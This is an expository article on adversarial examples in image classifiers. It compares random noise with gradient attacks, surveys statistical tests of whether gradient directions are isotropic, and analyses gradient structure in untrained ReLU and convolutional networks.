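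Two images show the size of the discrepancy. The attack fooled a network on a cat image at a length of 1.94, and 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations of length 19.4 also changed the label. Solving the formula for r gives a boundary distance of 0.61. For an aeroplane image with a recorded length of 0.39, 4 of 2,000 random perturbations changed the label, which gives a distance of 0.20. To produce these success rates, a flat boundary would have to lie at about a third of the recorded length for the cat and about half for the aeroplane.

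Adding noise to the CIFAR-10 images during training did not stop the attack. With noise drawn from a ball of radius 3.2, the attack succeeded on a larger share of images in eight of the nine problems tested. With a radius of 32, accuracy on new images fell by between 5 and 19 percentage points, and the attack still succeeded on at least 68% of the correctly classified images. The formula suggests why weak noise gives so little protection. A network can withstand 99% of random perturbations of length 3.2 with a boundary distance of only 0.13, so an adversarial perturbation much shorter than 3.2 can still change the label.

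### Rival classes, clipping and vanishing gradients

With more than two classes, an image's class has a boundary with each rival class. In a linear model, the image's distance to each boundary is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. Melamed and colleagues use this ratio to choose which class to attack. On two ImageNet images where a standard set of attacks had failed, they succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

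Random noise can change the label by crossing the boundary with any rival class. If the boundaries are flat, the probability of crossing at least one is at most the sum of the probabilities for each. If the boundaries with all 999 rivals on ImageNet were equally far away in unrelated directions, the noise would have to be about 120 times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation, compared with 388 times for a single rival. Usually a few rivals are much closer than the rest, so the reduction should be smaller.

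The loss gradient is also a worse guide to the nearest boundary when there are several rival classes. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient of the usual loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. Each weight is the model's probability for that class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. With two classes, the sum points straight at a flat boundary, but with more, it combines the directions towards several rivals and may not point at any of them.

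The same weights explain vanishing gradients. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, all the weights are close to zero, and so is the gradient. In the three-pixel logistic regression with a weight vector of length 3, an image with a score of 20 is 6.7 units from the boundary. The loss there is so flat that extending it in a straight line would put the boundary about 110 million units away. Dividing the score by the length of the score's gradient still gives the right distance. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the model's probability can round to exactly 1, which makes the loss gradient zero, so it has no direction. Vanishing gradients hinder attacks that follow the loss gradient but don't affect a random-direction attack.

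Clipping does affect random noise. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who needs a valid image has to clip any that fall outside this range. The value of a black pixel can then only rise. If the noise has standard deviation s, it rises by 0.4s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58s. Across the image, these average changes form a fixed perturbation that lowers the contrast by brightening dark pixels and darkening bright ones.

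In a 32×32 image whose values are all extreme, with s = 0.1, the fixed part has a length of 2.2. The random part typically moves the image only 0.058 along the gradient, so the fixed part has a larger effect once its alignment with the gradient exceeds 0.03 in either direction. Clipped noise is therefore not isotropic, and its success depends on which way the gradient points. Sutton and colleagues did not clip before classifying. In the cat example, the noise changed one pixel value by as much as 1.83, so the network was classifying inputs with values that no valid image could contain.

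### Between random noise and attacks

Noise can also be partly random and partly adversarial. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) takes the direction v found by an attack, adds κv to a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and rescales the sum to a fixed length. At κ = 0 the noise is isotropic, at least if length is Euclidean, and as κ grows its direction approaches v. The "directional perturbation risk" is the share of these perturbations that change the label.

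The flat-boundary model extends easily to this noise. The alignment with v is now about (κ + Z)/√d, where Z is a standard Gaussian number and κ is much smaller than √d. If v points straight at the boundary, the chance of success is

Q(r√d/ε − κ).

If the alignment of v with the direction of the boundary is a, κ becomes aκ. So κ is the number of standard deviations of alignment that the attack's direction adds.

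Rossolini tested four pretrained networks on 2,000 ImageNet images, with 256 random perturbations per image at each κ. His reference value is the fourth root of d, which is about 20 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. The table gives his results for a Euclidean length of 2. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a strong attack that takes many small gradient steps, here 20. Rossolini's own "directional noisy attack" averages gradients at noisy points around the current perturbation to find directions that tolerate noise.

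| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B | WideResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without noise | 100% | 99.9% | 91.4% | 99.7% |
| Noise tilted towards PGD | 6.9% | 8.2% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Noise tilted towards the fast gradient method | 20.0% | 29.2% | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Noise tilted towards the directional noisy attack | 26.6% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 20.3% |

PGD nearly always succeeds on its own, but its directions work worst when diluted with noise. On a flat boundary, this would mean that a is small, so much of PGD's perturbation does not lead towards the boundary. PGD may also exploit narrow regions behind a curved boundary, which is closer to Rossolini's interpretation. Either way, an attack's success rate is a poor estimate of the risk from random noise of the same length.

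Rossolini is too generous in calling the reference value "statistically plausible" on the grounds that the random part still makes up most of the perturbation's length. At κ = 20 the typical alignment with v is 0.05, which isotropic noise in 150,528 dimensions reaches with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁸⁶. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding probability is about 5×10⁻¹⁴. The percentages in the table therefore describe a mild attack by someone who already knows a good direction, and the risk from undirected noise is much lower.

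His experiment with purely random noise comes closer to measuring that risk. Even when he tried 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted the image if any one of them succeeded, far fewer images changed label than under attack, except at large perturbation sizes. By the cosine law, the best of that many draws has an alignment of about 4.7 standard deviations, well short of the reference value. The experiment also limits the largest change to any pixel value. If the noise is Gaussian and rescaled to meet this limit, as in the paper's definition of risk, its Euclidean length on ImageNet is about 4.6 times shorter than a sign pattern's under the same limit. In that case, part of the gap between noise and attack comes from length instead of direction.

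At κ = 5, a level that 700,000 isotropic draws nearly reach, the high-risk images were mostly those the network had classified with low confidence. Confidently classified images remained largely safe, even though many were vulnerable to a full attack. This fits the averaging argument, since a small gap between the top scores often means the boundary is nearby. But confidence is only a rough guide to distance, because distance also depends on how steeply that gap changes with the image.

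## How to test whether gradient directions are Gaussian

To test whether gradient directions are isotropic, a researcher can compute them for n images and compare them with n independent random unit vectors. There are usually far fewer images than pixel values per image. The standard ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images of 150,528 values each, and *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres* (Jiang and Pham, 2025) mentions a study of 74 brain scans with 62,501 values each. Some tests work well with so little data, but others would miss strong structure in any realistic number of images.

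### Histograms and random projections

The simplest check is a histogram of the gradients' coordinates. A Q–Q plot is more sensitive. It plots the sorted coordinates against the quantiles of a Gaussian, so Gaussian data fall on a straight line. Samani's result implies that a single random unit vector is enough to pass both checks, so we learn little from them about how gradients vary between images.

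A researcher can instead pick a random unit vector θ and test whether its dot products with the n gradient directions look Gaussian. This test compares images, but it has very little power. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under two mild conditions: nearly all the vectors have about the same length, and nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. Gradient directions meet the first condition automatically because they are all unit vectors.

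This happens because the randomness comes from θ. For any fixed gradient direction, the dot product with a random θ is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/d. Over draws of θ, the correlation between two images' dot products equals the cosine between their gradients. If most cosines are close to zero, the n dot products behave like n nearly uncorrelated draws from the same Gaussian, so their histogram is a bell curve regardless of the gradients' other properties.

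*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) showed that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If the gradients vary in length, as raw gradients do, most projections look like a mixture of bell curves of different widths. If the gradients all lie on one line, as in logistic regression, each projection takes only two values, which a histogram would show. Random projections can therefore show that gradients are confined to a few directions, but not that they are confined to a larger subspace.

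Suppose the gradient directions are spread evenly over a 1,000-dimensional subspace of the 150,528-dimensional pixel space, and this subspace is not lined up with the pixel axes. The gradients then occupy less than 1% of the dimensions. If the researcher draws a new θ for each image, the dot products have exactly the same distribution as under isotropy. If the researcher uses one θ for all images, the histogram is still a bell curve, with a standard deviation that typically differs from the isotropic value by about 2%.

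The shape of this curve is almost perfectly Gaussian. Its excess kurtosis, which measures the weight of the tails and is zero for a Gaussian, is −0.006. The standard error of the kurtosis in a sample of n images is about √(24/n), so bringing it down to 0.006 takes about 670,000 images, and reliably distinguishing the curve from a Gaussian takes several times more.

The width of the curve is more informative than its shape. Across many random choices of θ, the variance of the dot products would differ by about 4.5%, on top of sampling error. But common normality tests don't detect this difference, because they check only whether the data fit some Gaussian, whatever its width.

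### Comparing pairs of images

The cosine between the gradients of two images is a much better statistic. If the directions are isotropic in d dimensions, the mean squared cosine is 1/d, so a typical cosine at 150,528 dimensions is 0.0026. If the gradients lie in the 1,000-dimensional subspace, a typical cosine is 0.032, about 12 times larger. A test at the 5% level would then reject isotropy 87% of the time from a single pair of images.

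An attacker who draws random noise from within the subspace can make it one-twelfth as long as isotropic noise and have the same chance of crossing a flat boundary, because noise from the subspace has a typical alignment of 0.032 with every gradient.

With more images, a researcher can average the squared cosines over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs and take the reciprocal to estimate the effective dimension. Under isotropy, each squared cosine has a variance of about 2/d², which follows from the moments of the alignment given earlier. *On high-dimensional sign tests* (Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2013) shows that the cosines of any two pairs are then independent, even when the pairs share an image, so the variance of the average is the variance for one pair divided by the number of pairs. The relative error is therefore about 2/n. With 1,000 images, isotropic directions give an effective dimension of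 150,528, give or take about 300.

This leads to the Bingham test, whose statistic is approximately

z = (n/2)(d·m − 1),

where m is the mean squared cosine. Paindaveine and Verdebout proved that, under isotropy, a version of it tends to a standard Gaussian as n and d grow, regardless of their ratio. In the subspace example, 100 images give a z of about 7,500.

*Frame theory in directional statistics* (2011) describes the same test as a measure of how far the sample's second-moment matrix is from the identity divided by d. Computing the effective dimension directly from that matrix can be misleading. The calculation includes the cosine of each image's gradient direction with itself, which is always 1, so the result can't exceed the number of images, n. For 1,000 isotropic directions it would be about 993, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the directions lie in a 1,000-dimensional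 subspace. Leaving out the self-comparisons fixes this.

The test can also be too sensitive to be useful on its own. With 1,000 images, it has a 95% chance of rejecting isotropy if the gradients avoid 990 of the 150,528 dimensions, which would make almost no difference to an attacker. Jiang and Pham proved that no test can reliably detect a missing share of dimensions much smaller than 1/n. The effective dimension is therefore more informative than whether the test rejects.

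The Bingham test is weakest when the gradients favour a single unknown axis. According to *On the power of axial tests of uniformity on spheres* (2019), its power against weak structure of this kind falls to the false-alarm rate as the dimension grows. Suppose the mean squared alignment with one axis is c times its isotropic value and the rest is spread evenly. Then d·m − 1 is about (c − 1)²/d. At 150,528 dimensions, a 95% chance of detection requires about 100 images for c = 100 and about 12,000 for c = 10. A researcher who already has a candidate axis, for instance from a separate set of images, needs about 20 new images to confirm c = 10.

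### The average direction

The mean resultant length is the length of the average of the n gradient directions. It is 1 if they all point the same way. Under isotropy, the dot products between different directions average zero, so the squared length averages 1/n. For 1,000 images, the length is about 0.032 in any dimension.

The Rayleigh test rejects isotropy if this length is too large. *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* (2015) defines the test statistic R as n·d times the squared length. For a fixed dimension and many images, R follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Paindaveine and Verdebout proved that (R − d)/√(2d) tends to a standard Gaussian as n and d grow at any relative rates, though the chi-squared thresholds worked better in their simulations.

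Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) used the mean resultant length in *GradDiv* to study randomised networks, which draw new weights for every prediction. An attacker cannot know the next weights, but can average the gradient over many draws and follow the average. Lee and colleagues proved that, for small steps, the mean resultant length limits how much this attack raises the expected loss. They therefore trained networks with a penalty for gradients that point in similar directions.

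The test of this effect used one MNIST image of a handwritten digit and 100 gradients, one from each of 100 draws of the network. The penalty reduced the mean resultant length from 0.64 to 0.15, close to the 0.1 or so that 100 isotropic directions would give by chance. The average cosine between gradients from two draws fell from 0.40 to 0.013. The gradients were still not isotropic, because with 784 pixels the Rayleigh statistic is about 25 standard deviations above the value expected under isotropy.

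These measurements cover many networks but only one image. Lee and colleagues also estimated the concentration of the gradients for every test image, but they did so separately for each image, across draws of the network. Their results therefore don't show how the gradients of different images are spread in a single network.

The average direction has a serious weakness across images because the label can flip the gradient's sign. In logistic regression with 5,000 images of each label, every gradient lies on one line, but the directions cancel exactly and the mean resultant length is zero. The raw gradients can cancel too. Each is the weight vector w multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's constant term. If training finds the constant that minimises the loss, these derivatives sum to zero over the training set, and so do the gradients.

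Jiang and Pham note that the Rayleigh test cannot detect a standard family of distributions in which opposite directions are equally likely, however concentrated they are around one axis. In the subspace example, the usual one-sided test at the 5% level rejects isotropy only 45% of the time, and adding images does not help. Squared cosines avoid the problem because they are the same for a gradient and its reverse.

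### Singular values and the Marchenko–Pastur law

If the effective dimension is low, a researcher can find out how many directions dominate by stacking the gradient directions as the rows of an n × d matrix and computing its singular values. The squared singular values, divided by n, are the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample's second-moment matrix. They show how much of the gradients' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes, starting with the axis that captures the most.

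A sample's spectrum is uneven even when the gradients are isotropic, so an uneven spectrum alone is not evidence of structure. In the isotropic case, the true second-moment matrix has d equal eigenvalues, but the matrix estimated from n < d images has at most n nonzero ones, and chance makes some of these larger than others.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the spectrum to expect from chance. If n and d are large and γ = n/d is at most 1, the squared singular values of isotropic directions fall almost entirely between

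a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²,

with density √((b − x)(x − a))/(2πγx) at x. Their average is exactly 1, because each row has length one. The range is 0.84 to 1.17 for 1,000 images with 150,528 pixel values and 0.55 to 1.58 for 10,000 such images.

The range is much wider for smaller images. With 1,000 images of 3,072 values each, it runs from 0.18 to 2.47, and the top 100 axes account for about 21% of the total squared length, whereas 100 axes chosen in advance would account for 3.3% on average. The effect remains even when there are more images than pixels. With 10,000 images of the same size, the largest squared singular value is about 12 times the smallest. A fair comparison therefore uses the spectrum of the same number of random unit vectors, which a researcher can simulate or calculate from the law.

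Gradients with real structure differ clearly from this comparison. With 10,000 gradients from the 1,000-dimensional subspace, exactly 1,000 squared singular values are nonzero, all between about 4.7 and 17.3. A single favoured axis pushes the largest value above the Marchenko–Pastur range once n exceeds about d/(c − 1)², where c is again the excess over isotropy. A tenfold excess at 150,528 dimensions requires about 1,900 images.

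The singular values also give the effective dimension. The sum of their fourth powers equals the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of images, including each image with itself. Subtracting n removes the self-comparisons, and dividing the result by n(n − 1) gives the mean squared cosine.

### Structure that the second moments miss

Gradients that point equally often along each pixel axis have the same second-moment matrix as isotropic ones. Jiang and Pham give another example, with d + 1 directions that have a cosine of −1/d between every pair. If each gradient lies very close to one of these directions, chosen at random, the second moments almost match those of isotropic gradients.

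They proved that, when d is much larger than n², the Rayleigh and Bingham tests both fail to reject isotropy in this case. A test based on the largest squared cosine among all pairs, which Cai and colleagues proposed for detecting a few gradients that are unusually close together, also fails. These tests fail because they usually reject only when the statistic is large. Here nearly all pairs are much closer to perpendicular than they would be by chance, so with 100 images the Bingham z is about −50, which a two-sided test would detect.

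Jiang and Pham's test uses the whole distribution of the cosines. They proved that if the cosine between two independent draws has the same distribution as for uniform directions, the draws must be uniform. The test computes the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the observed cosines and the one expected under isotropy, then multiplies it by √(n(n − 1)/2). It rejects isotropy at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.36, the same threshold as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For 1,000 images, any gap above 0.0019 leads to rejection.

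The table compares the statistics for 1,000 images with 150,528 pixel values. The values come from the formulas above and are approximate.

| | Isotropic directions | Directions in a 1,000-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a random projection | 0.0026 | 0.0026, give or take 2% |
| Mean resultant length | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Typical cosine between two images | 0.0026 | 0.032 |
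| Largest absolute cosine among all pairs | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Effective dimension | 150,528 | 1,000 |
| Effective dimension with self-comparisons left in | 993 | 500 |
| Range of squared singular values | 0.84 to 1.17 | 0 to 4 |
| Gap in the distribution of cosines | usually below 0.0019 | 0.41 |

None of these statistics tests whether the gradient directions are related to what the images show. To test that, a researcher can compare the average cosine between gradients of images in the same class with the average for images in different classes. The researcher can then shuffle the class labels many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. To test for a relation with the boundary distance, the researcher can shuffle the distances instead of the labels.

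If the directions are not isotropic, they could still be Gaussian with unequal variances. Estimating the full covariance requires more images than pixels, but a researcher can still check the most important directions. To do so, they can find the leading singular vectors of the gradients from half of the images, project the gradients from the other half onto them, and test the projections for normality. Clusters of gradients are more likely to show along these directions than along random ones.

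### Published tests

No published study appears to formally test whether the gradient directions of an image classifier are normally distributed across images. The closest studies test other gradients. *Neural gradients are near-lognormal* (2020), for example, compares the gradients of a network's hidden layers with normal and lognormal distributions.

Other researchers have tested gradients with respect to the weights. These gradients vary as training moves from one small batch of images to the next. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) shows that the result depends heavily on which values are tested together. For one model, the coordinates within a single gradient followed a power law in 81.8% of training iterations and a Gaussian in only 0.3%. But the values of a single coordinate across iterations were Gaussian for 66.8% of the weights and never followed a power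 law. This doesn't establish isotropy, because the coordinates could still be correlated.

In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) subtracted the gradient of the full training set from the gradients of 1,000 random batches. They projected the differences onto 1,000 random unit vectors and checked the projections for normality with the Shapiro–Wilk and Anderson–Darling tests. For the image classifier ResNet18, the projections looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096 images, only early in training with batches of 256, and at no point with batches of 32.

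A random vector is Gaussian if all of its one-dimensional projections are. The paper treats its positive results as suggestive but not conclusive. The theorem of Diaconis and Freedman is a reason for more caution, since most projections can look Gaussian even when the vectors are not. The negative results are stronger evidence. For batches of 32, either the lengths of the vectors varied a great deal or many pairs were far from perpendicular, because otherwise most projections would have looked Gaussian.

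## Gradient directions in untrained networks

Before training, a network's weights are random draws from a known distribution, so we can calculate how its gradients are distributed instead of measuring them. The gradient distribution for one image across many networks is very different from the distribution across many images in one network.

### One image, many networks

The simplest case is a network with one layer of k hidden units and a single output, whose sign is the label. Each unit multiplies the image x by its own weight vector w. It then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by an output weight a, divided by √k. A unit is active if w·x is positive, and only active units contribute to the output's gradient with respect to the image:

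∇f(x) = (1/√k) × the sum of a·w over the active units.

With two classes, the loss gradient is a positive or negative multiple of this output gradient.

For one fixed image and random Gaussian weights, the gradient direction of a ReLU network is exactly uniform on the sphere. The gradient is a sum of many random vectors, which suggests a Gaussian, but the weight vectors also determine which units are active, so those in the sum all have a positive dot product with the image. This restricts them to half of the Gaussian distribution. Each is also multiplied by an output weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and this random sign restores the other half. The gradient therefore has the same distribution as if coin flips had chosen the active units. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved this for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer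 Random ReLU Networks* (2021).

Other activation functions give nearly the same result. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) splits the gradient of a two-layer network into a multiple of the image and a Gaussian vector perpendicular to it. The part along the image is no larger than a typical coordinate of the Gaussian vector.

The reason is a symmetry of the first layer: rotating the image has the same effect as rotating the layer's weights the opposite way, and Gaussian weights have the same distribution after any rotation. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends this argument to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. For these layers, the symmetry covers only rotations that mix the values within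 each position, in the same way at every position. A colour image has just three values per position, so this symmetry is far too weak to make the gradient direction uniform.

### Adversarial examples without training

A uniformly distributed gradient direction implies that adversarial examples exist. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the image doubles the output, so f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. If the decision boundary is flat, the image's distance from it is |f(x)| divided by the gradient's length, which equals the image's length times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. This cosine follows the alignment law, so its typical size is 1/√d. The distance is then about 1.8% of the image's length in 3,072 dimensions and 0.26% in 150,528.

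The hard part of the proof is showing that the network is close enough to linear over this distance. Daniely and Schacham showed this in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then showed that one step along the gradient is enough for two-layer networks with more hidden units than inputs, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021).

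Bartlett and colleagues generalised this to several layers. For any fixed nonzero image, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a gradient step of length at most

c·√(ln(1/δ)/d) times the length of the image

changes the sign of the output. The constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers, and no layer may be extremely narrow compared with the widest. The theorem needs a limit on depth, because the output of a random network is almost constant if its depth grows fast enough with d. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width.

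Bubeck and colleagues tested their result on 100 random networks of each size, with 100 random inputs per network. With one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, a gradient step changed the output's sign in every case. As the input dimension d grew, the inputs became longer, but the gradient's length and the required step size stayed about the same. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but only at larger sizes.

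We can also calculate what random noise does to such a network. Over random weights, the outputs of a wide two-layer ReLU network at two images separated by an angle θ are jointly Gaussian with correlation

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

In high dimension, isotropic noise is nearly perpendicular to the image, so adding noise of the same length as the image turns it by about 45 degrees. The network's outputs before and after adding the noise then have a correlation of 0.755, and the label changes with a probability of 23%, compared with 25% for a flat boundary. The flat-boundary model is therefore accurate here even for noise √d times longer than the typical boundary distance, far beyond the range that the theorems cover.

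These results show that a network can be vulnerable to small perturbations without having learned anything from data. They don't explain the errors of a trained network, because the labels an untrained network assigns are meaningless.

### One network, many images

With the weights fixed, we compare the gradients at two images, x and y, separated by an angle θ. Each gradient is a sum of a·w over the units active at that image. In their dot product, the terms that pair two different units nearly cancel because the output weights have random signs. This leaves one positive term for each unit active at both images.

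To count these units, project each weight vector onto the plane that contains x and y. The projection is equally likely to point in any direction. A unit is active at x if its projection lies within 90 degrees of x, which is half of the circle, and the same holds for y. The two half-circles overlap in an arc of angle π − θ, so a share (π − θ)/(2π) of the units is active at both images. The squared length of each gradient is proportional to the share active at one image, which is 1/2. The cosine between the gradients is therefore about

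[(π − θ)/(2π)] / (1/2) = 1 − θ/π.

In a wide network with high-dimensional inputs, the cosine stays close to this value, which is 1 for identical images, 2/3 for images 60 degrees apart and 1/2 for perpendicular ones.

Pixel values between 0 and 1 are never negative, so two unprocessed images are never more than 90 degrees apart. Every pair of gradients then has a cosine of at least about 1/2, and the effective dimension is at most about 4, whether the images have 3,072 pixel values or 150,528. Subtracting the average image first makes typical pairs of images roughly perpendicular, which gives an effective dimension close to 4.

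The direction of each image's gradient is uniformly distributed across untrained networks, so a researcher who draws a new network for every image would find isotropic gradients. If the researcher instead used a single network for all the images, they would reject isotropy after a few images.

The gradients all point partly along a common direction, the sum of a·w over all units, active or not. About half of these terms appear in any one gradient, so the cosine between the sum and each gradient is about √(1/2), or 0.71. Bubeck and colleagues noted that a step along this sum could replace the gradient step in their ReLU proof, which makes the new step a universal perturbation. It needs to be only about 1.4 times as long. But one fixed perturbation pushes all outputs the same way, so it can change positive labels to negative or the reverse, but not both.

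An attacker who knows nothing about the weights cannot use the common direction, because it is uniformly distributed over networks. Seeing a single gradient makes that direction usable. In 150,528 dimensions, the gradient at one image has a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient at a perpendicular image, about 190 times the typical alignment of a random direction.

### The effect of the label

The loss gradient points towards lower outputs if the correct label is positive and towards higher outputs if it is negative. The loss gradients of two images have a cosine of 1 − θ/π if the labels match and θ/π − 1 if they differ. If the labels are equally common and unrelated to the angles between images, the average cosine is zero, so the Rayleigh test could miss the structure, as in logistic regression. The effective dimension is still about 4.

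With more classes, the labels spread the loss gradients over more directions. Suppose the network has a separate output for each of C classes, with independent output weights, and gives every class about the same probability. In the weighted sum that Lyu and colleagues derived, the correct class's output gradient has a weight of 1/C − 1 and each of the others has a weight of 1/C. Multiplying out the weights still gives a cosine of 1 − θ/π for images of the same class, but gives −(1 − θ/π)/(C − 1) for images of different classes.

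If classes are equally common and images are perpendicular, averaging the squares gives an effective dimension of about 4(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. This is 36 for ten classes and about 4,000 for a thousand. Isotropic gradients would have an effective dimension of 3,072 for images of CIFAR-10 size and 150,528 for images of ImageNet size.

### How depth separates the gradients

In a wide network with several layers, each layer multiplies the cosine between two images' gradients by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the images' representations as they enter that layer. The cosine therefore shrinks with depth, at a rate that depends on how θ changes from layer to layer.

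Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, assumed that each image activates half of the units in every layer and that any two images share a quarter of them, as independent coin flips would. This corresponds to an angle of 90 degrees at every layer. The correlation between the gradients at two images then halves with each layer, so it is 1/2^L after L layers. (They define the correlation over random weights, for one derivative at a time, but for long gradient vectors it is close to the typical cosine.)

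Their assumption holds on average if the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to mean zero and variance one across a batch of images. Balduzzi and colleagues observed that without batch normalisation, the shared proportion rises with depth. The formula for the correlation between outputs explains why, because in a wide ReLU network it also gives the cosine between two images' representations after the next layer. The representations of two perpendicular images are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and about 29 after ten. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) uses this kind of layer-by-layer correlation to measure how much of the information that distinguishes two inputs survives. Because the representations become more similar, each new layer reduces the correlation between gradients by less than the one before. In deep networks,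 the gradient correlation falls roughly as the inverse cube of the depth instead of exponentially.

Residual networks add each layer's result to its input, so part of the gradient bypasses each layer unchanged, which preserves more of the correlation. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the correlation shrinks as (3/4)^L without batch normalisation and as about 1/(β√L) with it, where β is a factor that scales down each layer's contribution. The table applies these results to perpendicular images. The second row comes from the angle calculation, and the last two come from multiplying the theorem's factors for each layer.

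| Network | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with batch normalisation | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Plain, without batch normalisation | 0.034 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Residual, without batch normalisation | 0.056 | 6×10⁻⁷ | 3×10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, with batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Residual, with batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

A correlation of 0.71 limits the effective dimension of the output gradients to about 2. In the plain networks with 50 or more layers, the correlation is smaller than the cosines that arise by chance in 3,072 dimensions.

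Balduzzi and colleagues illustrated the loss of correlation by computing the derivatives of networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like brown noise, the path of a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. A 50-layer residual network fell in between. They called this loss of structure "shattering" and argued that it makes deep networks hard to train because different examples no longer have similar gradients.

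They also computed the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels in convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers, using batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. They divided the sum of the gradient matrix's squared singular values by the largest squared singular value and compared this ratio with that of a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. The ratio rose towards the Gaussian value with depth, much faster in plain networks than in residual ones.

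This is evidence that no single axis dominates the gradients of deep plain networks. It is weaker evidence of isotropy, because the measure depends only on the largest singular value. Gradients of equal length spread evenly over a 1,000-dimensional subspace of the 3,072 dimensions would still give about 73% of the Gaussian value. Shattering makes the gradients of different images unrelated, but they can still tend toward the same kinds of pattern.

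### Directions that the architecture favours

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for most common ReLU networks before training, the size of the gradient hardly depends on the architecture. The derivative with respect to each pixel value is typically of order 1/√d. The gradient's direction does depend on the architecture, and pooling layers are one of the main causes. These layers shrink an image by combining neighbouring values, usually by taking their average or maximum.

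Suppose a layer averages pairs of neighbouring pixels. Brightening one pixel of a pair and darkening the other by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, so the gradient has no component along this pattern, whatever the later weights are. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2020) studies a simplified linear model of this effect. The model describes an image by its frequencies, where low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and high ones are fine detail. It multiplies each frequency by a random weight and by a fixed number m, which is how strongly the pooling filter passes that frequency. It then subsamples the result and applies random output weights.

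The derivative with respect to each frequency is a product of m and independent random weights with mean zero. Derivatives at different frequencies are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of each is proportional to m². For a filter that averages neighbouring pairs in a row of pixels, m² falls from 1 for uniform brightness to 0 for a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. Its average over all frequencies is 1/2, so the gradient's mean squared alignment with a uniform change in brightness is about twice the value for an isotropic gradient.

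This covariance describes variation across networks. Within one network, every image has the same gradient direction, as in logistic regression. An attacker can use the covariance without knowing the weights, because the favoured frequencies follow from the architecture alone, but has to learn something about the weights to use the common direction of a two-layer network.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define an architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) as perpendicular directions in pixel space, ranked by how readily the network separates data along them. They estimate the NADs without training, from the eigenvectors of the gradient's covariance over random weights. The first few NADs look different for each architecture. Those of ResNet-18 combine regularly spaced frequencies, so the ranking does not simply run from low frequencies to high.

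To test whether such preferences matter, they built datasets that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. Each 32×32 grey image contained a fixed pattern v, added for one class and subtracted for the other, plus strong Gaussian noise in every direction except v. The pattern v had a different frequency in each dataset. They trained LeNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on 10,000 images per dataset.

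All the networks except LeNet fitted the training images almost perfectly, but they did well on new images for only some of the patterns. Even DenseNet, a very large network, did worse than logistic regression. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, accuracy became similar across frequencies. This is good evidence that pooling causes much of the preference, since the networks without pooling had more capacity to overfit and still did better on new images.

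When the NADs themselves were the patterns, accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last. The untrained network's gradients therefore predicted which patterns it would learn easily. The preference also matters for natural images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much less accurate after a rotation of pixel space that swapped the most favoured directions with the least favoured, although the rotation removed no information.

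Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, averaged the gradient's second moments over random weights and Gaussian inputs. For fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, the resulting matrix is proportional to the identity, and they call these networks isotropic. This is consistent with the effective dimension of 4 found above, because each two-layer network has its own common direction, which averaging over many networks removes. For LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, some structure remained after averaging.

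### Transformers

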